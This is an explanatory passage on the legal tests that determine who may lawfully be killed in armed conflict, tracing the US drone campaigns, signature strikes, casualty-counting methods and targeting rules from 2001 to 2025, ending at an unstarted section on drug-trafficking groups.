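# How redefining groups as combatants widens algorithm-assisted targeting

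## When the law of war lets a state kill someone as an enemy

Two bodies of international law govern when a state may kill a person. In ordinary life, human rights law requires police to try to arrest a man they suspect of smuggling drugs, and they may shoot him only to protect someone's life. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, applies once there is an armed conflict and allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep.

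Governments sometimes declare a criminal or militant group a military enemy, as the United States did in 2025 with groups it accuses of trafficking drugs. If the declaration were enough to make killing lawful, the state could kill any suspected smuggler in those groups instead of seeking arrest and trial. Armed forces use software to search surveillance data for people and places to attack, and what it finds depends on whom its users count as an enemy. Analysts can make two kinds of error. They can get a fact wrong, such as mistaking a clinic for a barracks, or they can get a category wrong by correctly identifying a man but wrongly treating him as someone the state may kill. Better cameras and software help only with errors of fact.

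### Which body of law applies

Human rights law forbids states to take life "arbitrarily", a term with a fairly precise meaning. In *Operation Southern Spear*, an article on the boat strikes in the online law journal Just Security, a group of specialists explain that United Nations principles on police use of firearms allow an officer to shoot to kill only when nothing less will protect life from an imminent threat. Courts have held states to that standard even when the people they killed were terrorists. The United States accepts that the right to life binds it outside its own territory. Its naval handbook follows the same logic for drug patrols, allowing a crew to fire warning shots or disable a boat but to use lethal force only in self-defence.

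In an armed conflict, a state can target people because of their status, such as being an enemy combatant, as well as because of what they are doing at that moment. The Pentagon's official reading of the law, the *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), treats combatants as lawful targets even while they queue for food, play games or sleep. The manual cites a card that the 101st Airborne Division gave its soldiers in Iraq in 2003. In one example on the card, an unarmed enemy soldier sees a US soldier and only stares, and the correct response is given as shooting him. The exception is a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because of capture, surrender, wounds or shipwreck.

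Because the law of war permits so much more killing, governments have an obvious reason to claim that it applies. But they cannot decide whether it does. Armed conflict is "a legal status that turns on objective facts", according to a 2026 summary in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* archive. A president can declare war on a gang without creating an armed conflict, and an armed conflict can exist without any declaration. Similarly, *Who Counts as a Combatant*, an explainer on Military.com, notes that calling someone a terrorist or a narco-trafficker does not change that person's legal status.

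The appeals judges in Tadić, the first case heard by the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found that a non-international armed conflict exists where there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. Later judges drew two tests from this definition, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the group, and the Pentagon has adopted both. The tests are meant to distinguish war from banditry, short-lived uprisings and isolated terrorism.

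To assess organisation, the tribunal looked for a command structure with some discipline, a headquarters, control of territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, the ability to plan military operations, and someone who could agree to a ceasefire and enforce it. A well-organised drug cartel may still fail this test, because the structure has to be one for fighting. Intensity has no fixed threshold, so the judges considered the number of clashes and casualties, how long the clashes lasted, what weapons the sides used, how much they destroyed and how many civilians fled.

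A group's motive does not affect whether it can be party to an armed conflict, so a group that fights only for money can be one. Just Security's *Striking Drug Cartels Under the Jus ad Bellum* finds a good case that Colombia and Mexico have at times been in armed conflicts with certain cartels. Most drug trafficking is not part of an armed conflict because it involves nothing like combat.

It is harder to say whether a state's own attacks can supply the violence needed for an armed conflict. The same essay, written after the first boat strike, holds that continued American attacks on a gang would at some point cross the threshold. The later article on Operation Southern Spear is much more sceptical and stresses that only one side has used military means. If the earlier view is right, a government can bring the more permissive rules into force through attacks that were unlawful when they began,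 provided that the group it attacks has the structure of an armed force.

### Whether a state may use force abroad at all

A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest forms of force as armed attacks, and judges gravity by scale and effects. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough. Both readings require a use of force, and shipping drugs is not one, according to the Just Security essay on self-defence. Drugs do kill people, but only after others have distributed and sold them and users have chosen to buy them.

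Even a state that has suffered an armed attack may respond with force only if the force is necessary, meaning that policing or other peaceful measures would not be enough, and proportionate, meaning that it is no more than ending the attack requires. There is also a long-running dispute over whether an attack by a group with no state behind it triggers Article 51. The United States and its NATO allies have acted since September 2001 as though it does, but the Court has twice hesitated to agree. If the group is in a third country that has not consented to a strike, the responding state usually has to argue that the country is unwilling or unable to stop the group, a theory that some states reject.

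The two questions can have different answers. A Russian strike on a Ukrainian tank column hits a lawful target but still breaches the Charter, as every Russian operation in that war does. Conversely, a state may have a right to defend itself against a group with which it is not yet in an armed conflict, but human rights law then limits whom it may kill in doing so. A valid claim of self-defence therefore does not establish that soldiers may kill any particular person as an enemy.

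### Who may be attacked

Once a non-international armed conflict exists, a state may attack three groups of people: soldiers who have turned their weapons on their own government, members of an organised armed group, and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Nearly all the disagreement is about how to distinguish civilians from members of an armed group.

A civilian who directly participates in hostilities loses protection from attack for as long as the participation lasts. A farmer who plants a bomb at night is a lawful target while he plants it and while he travels there and back. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of war, set out three conditions for direct participation in its guidance. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must do it to help one side against the other. The Department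 of Defense uses similar considerations but weighs them together with others, such as how close the act is to the fighting and whether soldiers traditionally do that kind of work.

If civilians can be targeted only while they directly participate in hostilities, a man who fights every night and farms every day regains protection each morning. The ICRC addresses this case with the concept of a continuous combat function, a lasting role in an armed group that consists of preparing, carrying out or commanding acts that would themselves count as direct participation. A person with this role can be targeted at any time. The ICRC treats everyone else who works for the group as a civilian, including cooks and recruiters. People who build roadside bombs or repeatedly smuggle in weapons also remain civilians, unless they do so for a specific operation.

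The American category is wider. The Department treats belonging to a hostile armed group as a ground for attack in its own right, whether or not the person has ever taken part in the fighting. Its reasoning is that a member shares in the group's hostile intent and that the group can hand him a combat role whenever it likes. Membership can be formal, with an oath, a rank or a name on a list. Where no such evidence exists, the Department accepts other signs, among them access to safehouses that outsiders could not enter, travel along the group's clandestine routes and travel with its members in remote places. Membership can also be functional, which takes in anyone who does work for the group like that of an army's combat, combat support or combat service support troops. (The Military.com explainer reports that the Manual adopts the continuous combat function. The Manual's text does not bear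 this out, since the Department of Defense writes there that it has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's guidance.)

Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, presents the two positions as those of a private organisation, the ICRC, and a state, the United States, that had by then been fighting for over fifteen years. Experience of fighting explains some of the difference between them. The Manual quotes a State Department lawyer who reported in 2012 that military users found the ICRC guidance "too rigid and complex". The better argument for the American view is parity. A soldier who has trained to fight but spends the war in the supply corps is a lawful target at any time. It is hard to see why someone who does the same job for the rebels should be safe, and harder still to see why a full-time bomb-maker should be. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*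 accepts this argument and calls the overall American approach reasonable.

According to the same essay, the problem is the evidence of membership that the Department accepts. Many of the signs it uses come from lawsuits by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The courts in those cases were deciding whether the government could keep holding a prisoner, and the power to detain is broader than the power to kill. American judges also tend to defer to the government on such matters. One court found that staying at an al-Qaeda guesthouse was "overwhelming" evidence of membership in the group. But people in a town that an armed group governs may have little choice about using its guesthouses.

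Parity between armed groups and state armies can also weaken the Department's position. Private contractors who accompany a state's army remain civilians, whereas the Manual treats people who accompany an armed group and support it as members. The Manual contains no warning about groups with a political or social wing. Hamas is a clear example of such a group, since according to the Just Security article on the boat strikes, its armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, was an organised armed group but Hamas as a whole was not. The Department also puts the burden on a former member to show the opposing forces "clearly and affirmatively" that he has quit, which could get him killed if he still lives under the group's rule.

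The broad view is strongest for people whose daily work keeps the attacks going. It weakens as the evidence shifts from what a person does to where he sleeps and whom he travels with, which surveillance records most easily.

### A lookout, a cook, a driver and a financier

The lookout is the easiest of the four cases. The Department lists acting as a lookout for fighters during a military operation as direct participation, and the ICRC's three conditions support the same conclusion because the warning contributes directly to a particular attack. How long he stays a target depends on whether this is his regular job. If he did it once, he regains his protection when he goes home. If he does it regularly, the ICRC would probably find that he has a continuous combat function, and the Department would find that he is a member of the group. A boy who watches for the police on behalf of drug dealers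 does much the same thing, but he is not taking part in hostilities because there is no armed conflict.

The ICRC considers a group's cook a civilian unless he also fights. The Department asks whether his work resembles that of an army's support troops, who include cooks, so a cook who lives with the group and takes its orders could count as a functional member. It is less clear whether a villager who sells the group bread could also count, and Just Security's essay on membership criticises the Manual for containing nothing that would exclude people who merely provide food.

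A civilian driver who takes ammunition to a firing position at the front is participating directly in hostilities on both views. The experts whom the ICRC consulted concluded that driving it from a factory to a port is not direct participation, because too many steps lie between the drive and any shot. One of those experts, who has also written on Operation Southern Spear, reports that they agreed on this unanimously. The truck is still a lawful target, but an attacker has to count the driver's likely death as harm to a civilian. If the driver belongs to the group, the American view allows an attack on him anywhere along the road and even on his day off.

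Financiers are the furthest from the fighting. The US Defense Department says civilians keep their protection when they buy war bonds or pay taxes, and under the ICRC's test, funding is too remote from any particular attack to remove that protection. A treasurer inside the group is a closer call under the American test, because the role resembles that of an army paymaster.

The United States also claims a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including exports that pay for its weapons. Most states do not accept this. In 2008 NATO commanders in Afghanistan disagreed about whether they could attack drug traffickers and drug facilities that funded the insurgency, and those who thought it unlawful prevailed. Even under the American theory, a right to destroy goods does not make the people who carry them fighters. When the Islamic State was selling oil to fund its war, the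 Pentagon concluded that the drivers who took the oil to market were civilians, despite political pressure to decide otherwise.

### The rules for each attack

Three rules apply to every strike in an armed conflict. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. An object counts as military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (in the law of self-defence, proportionality instead limits the overall response). The rule on precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians.

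All three rules depend on how people are classified. The death of a lawful target does not count in the proportionality assessment, and attackers owe that person no precautions. If a state reclassifies the cook and the driver as enemies, it gains two targets, and a strike on the house where they are sleeping appears to harm fewer civilians. The commander can apply the proportionality rule scrupulously and still reach the wrong answer because the state's definition of the enemy was wrong.

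Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty ratified by 177 states but not the United States, requires commanders to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure of that person's status. Until 2023 the Pentagon rejected this duty, and its Manual stated that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It reasoned that enemy fighters would exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians.

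In July 2023 the Department reversed its position. Under the revised passage, "commanders and other decision-makers must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The passage describes this presumption as the starting point for a good-faith judgement, and a footnote adds that courtroom rules of evidence do not govern combat. Caroline Krass, the Department's general counsel, explained the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She also pointed to a new section on feasible ways to verify a target and insisted that commanders could still act quickly, including in high-intensity wars.

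Not all military lawyers welcomed the Pentagon's new presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, object in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the treaty rule applies only where there is doubt, while the Pentagon's presumption applies to everyone from the outset. They ask whether a soldier must overcome it before aiming a weapon or measuring the range. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warns that the change could endanger both groups. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considers the revision legally significant and confusing to put into practice.

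These critics may be overestimating how much the new sentence requires. Some information must indicate a military target, but the sentence doesn't specify a degree of certainty, and the commander judges whether the information meets the requirement. More importantly, the presumption applies to doubts about facts. If a commander has a report that a man slept at a safehouse, and the Manual lists access to safehouses as a sign of membership, the commander already has information pointing to a lawful target. The presumption may then be overcome without anyone asking whether the category was sound. The rule on leaving a group is also in tension with the presumption, because it requires a former member to prove that he has returned to civilian life. The Just Security essay on membership recommends that the Department state plainly that the presumption also applies in its passages on armed groups.

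### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Software can enter this process at two different points. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, but a person gives the order to strike. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself once switched on. The entry's examples include a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area and the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. People can supervise such weapons and switch them off, but they often cannot react fast enough for their supervision to make much difference.

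The line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons is unclear. According to the entry, the sentry gun still counts as autonomous even with an off switch. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what the term means, even though the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012.

A program that ranks a thousand names for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if the officer looks at each name only briefly. The definition depends on who selects the target and who fires, and does not cover how the names got onto the list. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to the officer who approves a strike from that list just as they would if an analyst had compiled it by hand.

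## What the drone campaigns after 2001 established

Officials in Washington approved killings from lists of names years before software could rank a thousand of them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the American military's elite raiding units, used armed drones to kill people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, outside the battlefields of Afghanistan and Iraq. By October 2012 the campaign had killed nearly 3,000 people by some estimates, Whitlock, Miller and colleagues (2012) reported in the Washington Post. Government lawyers had widened the category of enemy in stages to justify these strikes.

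### From the September 11 attackers to "associated forces"

Within days of the attacks, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines planned, carried out or aided the attacks, and against anyone who sheltered them. It does not name any country or mention groups that later took up al-Qaeda's cause.

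Successive governments filled that gap with the phrase "associated forces". The Department of Justice set out the reasoning in a white paper on killing citizens abroad, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011). The paper counts any group that would be a co-belligerent under the law of war as an associated force, which means roughly a group that has joined the fight on al-Qaeda's side. It cites a 2009 court ruling about whom the government may detain, so, as with the Pentagon's evidence of membership, a rule about detention became a rule about killing. The label applies to a whole group, so everyone officials regard as a member becomes a possible target, even if Congress has never voted on that group.

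Critics cited the Tadić definition of armed conflict, which requires protracted violence, and argued that the war in Afghanistan does not extend to a country with much less fighting just because al-Qaeda operates there. The Justice Department's lawyers conceded that there was little precedent either way, but they had found no authority for measuring the intensity of the violence separately in each country from which an enemy operates. They considered it enough that al-Qaeda or an associate had a "significant and organized presence" in a country and planned attacks on Americans from there. To respect that country's sovereignty, the United States would need either the country's consent or a finding that the country was unwilling or unable to act.

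This argument is persuasive for a commander who crosses from Afghanistan into Pakistan and keeps running the same war. It is much weaker for a separate organisation in another region that declares itself an ally. If the argument is applied to that organisation, nobody has to show that the fighting with it amounts to an armed conflict.

### A broader idea of imminence

The white paper covers cases like that of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda preacher whom a CIA drone killed in Yemen in September 2011. *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported that Justice Department lawyers had already advised that deliberation inside the executive branch could satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The white paper allows such a killing under three conditions. An informed, high-level official must have determined that the person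 poses an imminent threat of violent attack, capture must be infeasible, and the operation must follow the law of war.

An imminent attack is normally one that is about to happen. The Department's lawyers wrote that the government does not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" will take place in the immediate future. They reasoned that some al-Qaeda members are always plotting and would attack as often as they could. They added that the government cannot know of every plot, so it can never be confident that no attack is close, and that it may have only a brief chance to strike. By this reasoning, an official may treat a leader who is continually involved in planning attacks as an imminent threat at any time. The same applies to a member who was recently involved in threatening activities, if there is no evidence that he has given them up.

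The lawyers had a point, since a government that waits until hijackers reach the airport has waited too long. But their premises about timing concern al-Qaeda as a whole and always apply, so officials only have to establish the targeted man's role. A lack of news about him counts against him, much as a former member is expected to show that he has quit under the Pentagon's Manual. Officials may call capture infeasible if they cannot manage it within the "window of opportunity", if the host country refuses, or perhaps if it would put American personnel at undue risk. A short window therefore helps to show both that the threat is imminent and that capture is infeasible.

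The lawyers also concluded that no court was an appropriate place to examine these judgements. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objected that they had assumed the target was a senior operational leader and then reasoned that he needed no hearing, when a hearing would examine whether he was one. In the Department's defence, the white paper covers only senior leaders who are citizens and does not try to set out the minimum the law requires. That leaves open how much less might be enough for a foreigner or a minor figure.

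Officials could stretch the threat test. Baitullah Mehsud led the Pakistani Taliban, which at the time mainly attacked Pakistan's own government. According to Becker and Shane, the CIA doubted that he qualified as a target, since he posed no imminent danger to the United States. Officials in Pakistan, whose tacit consent the drone programme needed, were nevertheless keen to see him killed. President Obama and his advisers decided that he qualified because he threatened American personnel in Pakistan. The CIA's director warned the White House that innocent people would certainly die. The strike went ahead in August 2009 and killed Mehsud and his wife.

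### How a name reached the kill list

The National Counterterrorism Center, a clearing house for threat data with no forces of its own, compiled candidates for the target lists from databases on al-Qaeda. It used secret criteria set by the White House, such as who led operations and who the key "facilitators" were. Analysts from several agencies reviewed the list every three months. A panel of senior officials chaired by John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, then considered the names before they went to the president. Officials told Whitlock and colleagues that objections were rare.

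Becker and Shane describe livelier meetings for Yemen and Somalia, where more than a hundred officials would join a video conference run by the Pentagon and a name could take five or six sessions to approve. Participants could evidently raise questions about the categories themselves. One asked what a facilitator was: "If I open a gate and you drive through it, am I a facilitator?" The CIA chose its targets in Pakistan through a separate, more closed process.

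A leaked Pentagon study, described in The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, sets out how the military got strikes approved in 2011 and 2012. A JSOC task force put together the case against a person and summarised it on a "baseball card". The card went through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and the president's senior advisers to the president. If he approved it, JSOC had sixty days to strike. Before striking, the task force also needed agreement from each of the regional command, the American ambassador, the CIA's station chief and, in principle, the host government.

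The accounts disagree about how closely Obama was involved. The leaked slide shows him approving each target but not each strike, while both newspapers reported that he signed off on the strikes in Yemen and Somalia. An ACLU lawyer pointed out that the sixty-day period is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat. A former special operations officer added that analysts had to start the case over if the period ran out, which could create pressure to strike before it expired.

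The Center developed a broader database, the "disposition matrix", alongside the existing kill lists. It recorded each suspect's biography, location and associates, and a plan for dealing with him wherever he appeared. If he turned up in Saudi Arabia, the Saudis could arrest him. If he travelled by sea to Somalia, the navy could pick him up, and in Yemen the options were to kill him or have the Yemenis seize him. Some officials told Whitlock and colleagues that the government had not put the matrix into use because it was too cumbersome. Others saw it as a blueprint for a campaign they expected to last at least another decade.

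In June 2012 the military's lists had only sixteen approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia. Yet the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes, counted at least 54 American attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. Even allowing for the CIA's separate list and for changes in the names, probably only a small part of the dead were on any list. Killing people on the lists also made room for new names. William Daley, Obama's chief of staff in 2011, recalled asking what happened after each success: "the guy's driver, who's No. 21, becomes 20?"

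### Signature strikes

Many of the people drones killed were never on a target list, because the operators did not know who they were. In a signature strike, operators attack unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Early in 2008 President Bush allowed strikes in Pakistan on, for example, convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided that the risk to civilians seemed low. By that summer the standard had dropped to "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it," according to an official quoted in Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*.

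Obama kept the practice in Pakistan. He initially refused to extend it to Yemen, but in 2012 he allowed it there under a new name, "terrorist attack disruption strikes". Officials said the new criteria were tighter and required evidence of a threat to the United States.

The government never published its signatures, so the public knows them only from officials' mostly anonymous remarks to journalists. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects these remarks. Some of the signatures are specific, such as strangers assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others are as vague as "large groups of armed men", and Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials at the State Department complained that the CIA's criteria were too lax, since men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be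 farmers rather than bomb-makers.

In the first drone killing in Yemen, in November 2002, the CIA was after a named man, Abu Ali al-Harithi, and an analyst had recognised his voice on an intercepted call from the car. The CIA did not know who the five other men in the car were, and one turned out to be an American citizen. An unnamed official said that the agency would not have fired if the women in the group had been in the same vehicle. Zenko argues that signature strikes go back to this attack, but that stretches the term, because the CIA had identified its target. The strike is better evidence of the habit of treating men as enemies because of whom they are with.

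Strikes on named people could also depend on patterns. In September 2010, aircraft bombed a convoy in the Afghan province of Takhar to kill a Taliban official whom special forces had been tracking through his telephone. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), the man they killed was Zabet Amanullah, a campaign worker for a parliamentary candidate. Nine other campaign workers died with him, and the NATO-led force announced that it had killed its target and "nine other militants". One of the people involved later told an investigator, "We were not tracking the names". In Uruzgan that year, a drone crew watching three vehicles described adolescents as "military-aged males" and took prayer as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then killed at least 23 people, all civilians.

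### Which signatures could be lawful

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined these signatures one at a time. He tested the strikes against both the law of war and human rights law, because a valid claim of self-defence does not settle whom a state may kill. Under the law of war, he asked whether the behaviour would make a person a lawful target and whether there was enough evidence that the person was doing it, according to the UCLA International Institute's (2013) report of a lecture he gave. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes.

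Heller accepts two signatures as legally sufficient. The first is transporting weapons. He does not count merely carrying a weapon, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. The second is being in a known al-Qaeda compound, but a compound used mainly for civilian purposes is a target only while someone is using it for military purposes. He is more permissive about transporting weapons than the Red Cross's experts were about ammunition drivers.

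He rejects three signatures: being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, "consorting" with known militants, and travelling with other armed men by truck through territory that al-Qaeda controls. Better evidence would not fix these signatures, though the UCLA report describes them as failures of evidence, because the categories themselves can include men who are not fighters. A perfect camera could establish that a man is 25, lives in an area of known terrorist activity and had lunch with a militant, and he still might not be a fighter.

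The signature "facilitating terrorist activity" could be lawful or unlawful, depending on what officials mean by it. Heller would include guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory and supplying ammunition during fighting, but not recruiting, propaganda, financing or giving fighters food, lodging or logistical support. The Pentagon's broader idea of functional membership covers some of the people he excludes, so a military lawyer could consider the same signature lawful when Heller would not.

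All of this assumes that the law of war applies, which Heller disputes for some of the strikes. His *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) concludes that most of the signature strikes permitted by the law of war would be unlawful under human rights law, and that some might amount to crimes against humanity. He also finds a number of signature strikes legal.

Even acceptable signatures are hard to support with evidence. To confirm that an unknown man belongs to an armed group, analysts usually have to follow him over time and combine intercepted calls with reports from informants. Heller doubts that low-ranking militants received that much attention, or that the United States had enough sources in remote parts of Pakistan and Yemen to provide it. International law also sets no agreed level of certainty for such judgments.

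### Counting the dead as enemies

Becker and Shane reported that the Obama administration in effect counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This rule determined how the administration recorded the dead after a strike, and not necessarily whom it could target, though critics often treat the two as the same.

Officials defended the method as common sense. They argued that al-Qaeda is secretive and paranoid, so a man found beside one of its leaders or in an area of known terrorist activity is probably involved. ProPublica asked the White House about the report for *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, and an anonymous official confirmed a narrower version, saying that if fighting-age men were in a house where others were known to be building bombs, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that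 effort". That inference is reasonable for a bomb factory but much less so for a whole "strike zone", and ProPublica could not establish which version the CIA used or whether the military used the same one.

The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* draws on leaked documents about Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. It reports that airstrikes killed 219 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom only about 35 were "jackpots", the people the strikes were meant to kill. During five months of that period, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people and 19 jackpots. It is unclear whether the 155 include the 19, but either way nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. Twenty-seven ground raids captured 61 people and killed two.

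Afghanistan was a battlefield, and the companions of a Taliban commander may well have been fighters, so these figures are not an error rate. The documents cannot show how many were fighters, because the military recorded the unidentified dead as "enemy killed in action". The intelligence official who leaked the documents said that the military applied this label to any man of military age unless evidence proved that he was not a combatant. After one strike aimed at a Taliban subcommander named Qari Munib, the military recorded an enemy killed while it was still waiting for confirmation that the dead man was Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that ground forces had killed Munib the previous day.

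The military also calculated a success rate, apparently by dividing jackpots by missions, which gave 70 per cent for the 27 airstrikes. Dividing jackpots by people killed gives about 12 per cent. The military's figure does not change with the number of bystanders killed in each strike.

The default label hides mistakes because the official count of dead civilians includes only those whom evidence later clears. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 40 of them civilians, and evidence later clears one civilian in twenty. The official count will be two. It will also be two if only ten of the men are civilians but evidence clears one in five. The count therefore depends on both how many civilians died and how hard investigators look.

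The US military seldom investigated reports of civilian casualties thoroughly. Researchers who reviewed 228 of its inquiries in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria found that officials had inspected the site in 16 per cent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in about a fifth. US Africa Command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The command replied that it could not reach areas held by the militants and had other ways of assessing claims. By early 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, put the number between 71 and 139.

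More investigation would uncover factual errors, but it would not reveal that people had been wrongly classed as combatants if investigators used the same definition of an enemy as the people who chose the target. If that definition includes any man of military age near a militant, investigators would find no mistake in a strike that killed seven such men, whatever the men were doing there.

### How the government defended the campaigns

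Officials mostly defended the killing of known individuals. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, spoke of "high-level al-Qaeda leaders who are planning attacks". Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, pointed out that armies have long been allowed to kill known members of the enemy. Brennan called a strike the last resort, after officials had gone through a checklist that covered capture, the quality of the intelligence and how imminent the threat was. Officials also argued that drones could wait. James Jones, Obama's first national security adviser, said that operators often called off a strike at the last moment because other people were near the target, and kept the drone overhead until those people left.

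A US official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as strikes on named people had. By late 2012 the CIA's list of al-Qaeda targets in Pakistan had fallen below ten, from as many as two dozen. If these figures are right, the patterns did identify some real enemies, but the figures don't show how many other people fitted the same patterns. As Zenko noted in 2012, no official had defended signature strikes on the record, so the government's public case covered only the strikes on named people, which were the smaller part of the campaign.

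The claim that drone strikes are precise is also open to doubt. Brennan said in 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in nearly a year of strikes. A senior official later put the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits", but three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane they did not believe it could be so low. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He blamed the narrow view from a drone's camera and the scattered network of people who interpret the footage.

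Haymaker's own planners judged its effect on al-Qaeda's leadership in the region "marginal". It killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, and the group could easily replace those losses. Mistakes could also create the kind of enemy the campaign targeted. Early in the Afghan war, a business rival denounced Haji Matin, a timber trader, as a militant. American forces bombed his house and killed several of his family. He became a formidable insurgent commander, and his face later appeared on a chart of Munib's associates.

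### The rules for strikes outside war zones

In May 2013 the White House published policy standards for strikes away from recognised battlefields. The standards were stricter than the government thought the law required. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and be impossible to capture. Commanders needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be injured or killed. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) reported that officials had to review the case against each person every year and reconsider it quickly if capture became possible. Woods (2013) found that signature strikes still looked set to continue.

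Near certainty is a demanding standard, but it describes what officials believed and depends on whom they counted as civilians. In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, an American and an Italian. The White House said that after near-continuous surveillance, officials had been nearly certain the hostages were not there.

The standards applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* points out that this is a policy term with no legal meaning. A president could therefore exempt a place from the standards by relabelling it. Obama did so in 2016 for the Libyan city of Surt, where the Libyan government had asked for help against the Islamic State. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* treats the episode as proof of how malleable the standards were. The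 Pentagon had by then carried out 420 airstrikes in the city.

President Trump did the same for parts of Somalia in March 2017, reportedly removing the near-certainty rule there. Later that year he replaced Obama's standards with his own *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*. American strikes in Somalia rose from 14 in 2016 to 63 in 2019. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the burden of proof had "changed dramatically". In his understanding, four things could now make someone in these areas a lawful target: age, sex, being in a place whose population was thought to support al-Shabaab, the country's main jihadist group, and being close to its members. The first three describe most of the men in a village in such a place. Africa Command denied that these were the standards but would not say what the standards were.

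Amnesty International investigated five strikes and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Airstrikes Are Killing Civilians in Somalia*. One of the strikes, in November 2017, hit three men who had stayed out late irrigating fields and lain down to sleep under a tree. Eighteen people told Amnesty that none of the three belonged to al-Shabaab. Africa Command replied that the men were members and had not been asleep. When Congress asked its commander whether the United States was at war in Somalia, he said, "I wouldn't characterize that we're at war". That answer may have been politically convenient, but a state can lawfully kill people for belonging to a group only in an armed conflict.

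President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022, and the new rules lasted just over two years. Outside Iraq and Syria, operators needed the president's permission to strike a suspected militant and near certainty that the strike would harm no civilians. Kokotakis (2023) reported these requirements when the government released part of the memorandum that set them out.

On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and brought back the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures* from his first term. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that these rules have governed American strikes on terrorist targets since then. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased the limits on commanders. It also widened the range of targets beyond senior leaders, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on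 military raids, airstrikes*. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), a White House spokesman defended the change as an end to "Biden-era bureaucracy".

If a target already has an official terrorist designation, senior officers may now order a strike without asking the White House, according to a defence official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Officials therefore decide who counts as an enemy when they make the designation, perhaps months before anyone proposes a strike, and the officer who approves the strike mainly has to check the facts.

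## How drug-trafficking groups became military targets in 2025

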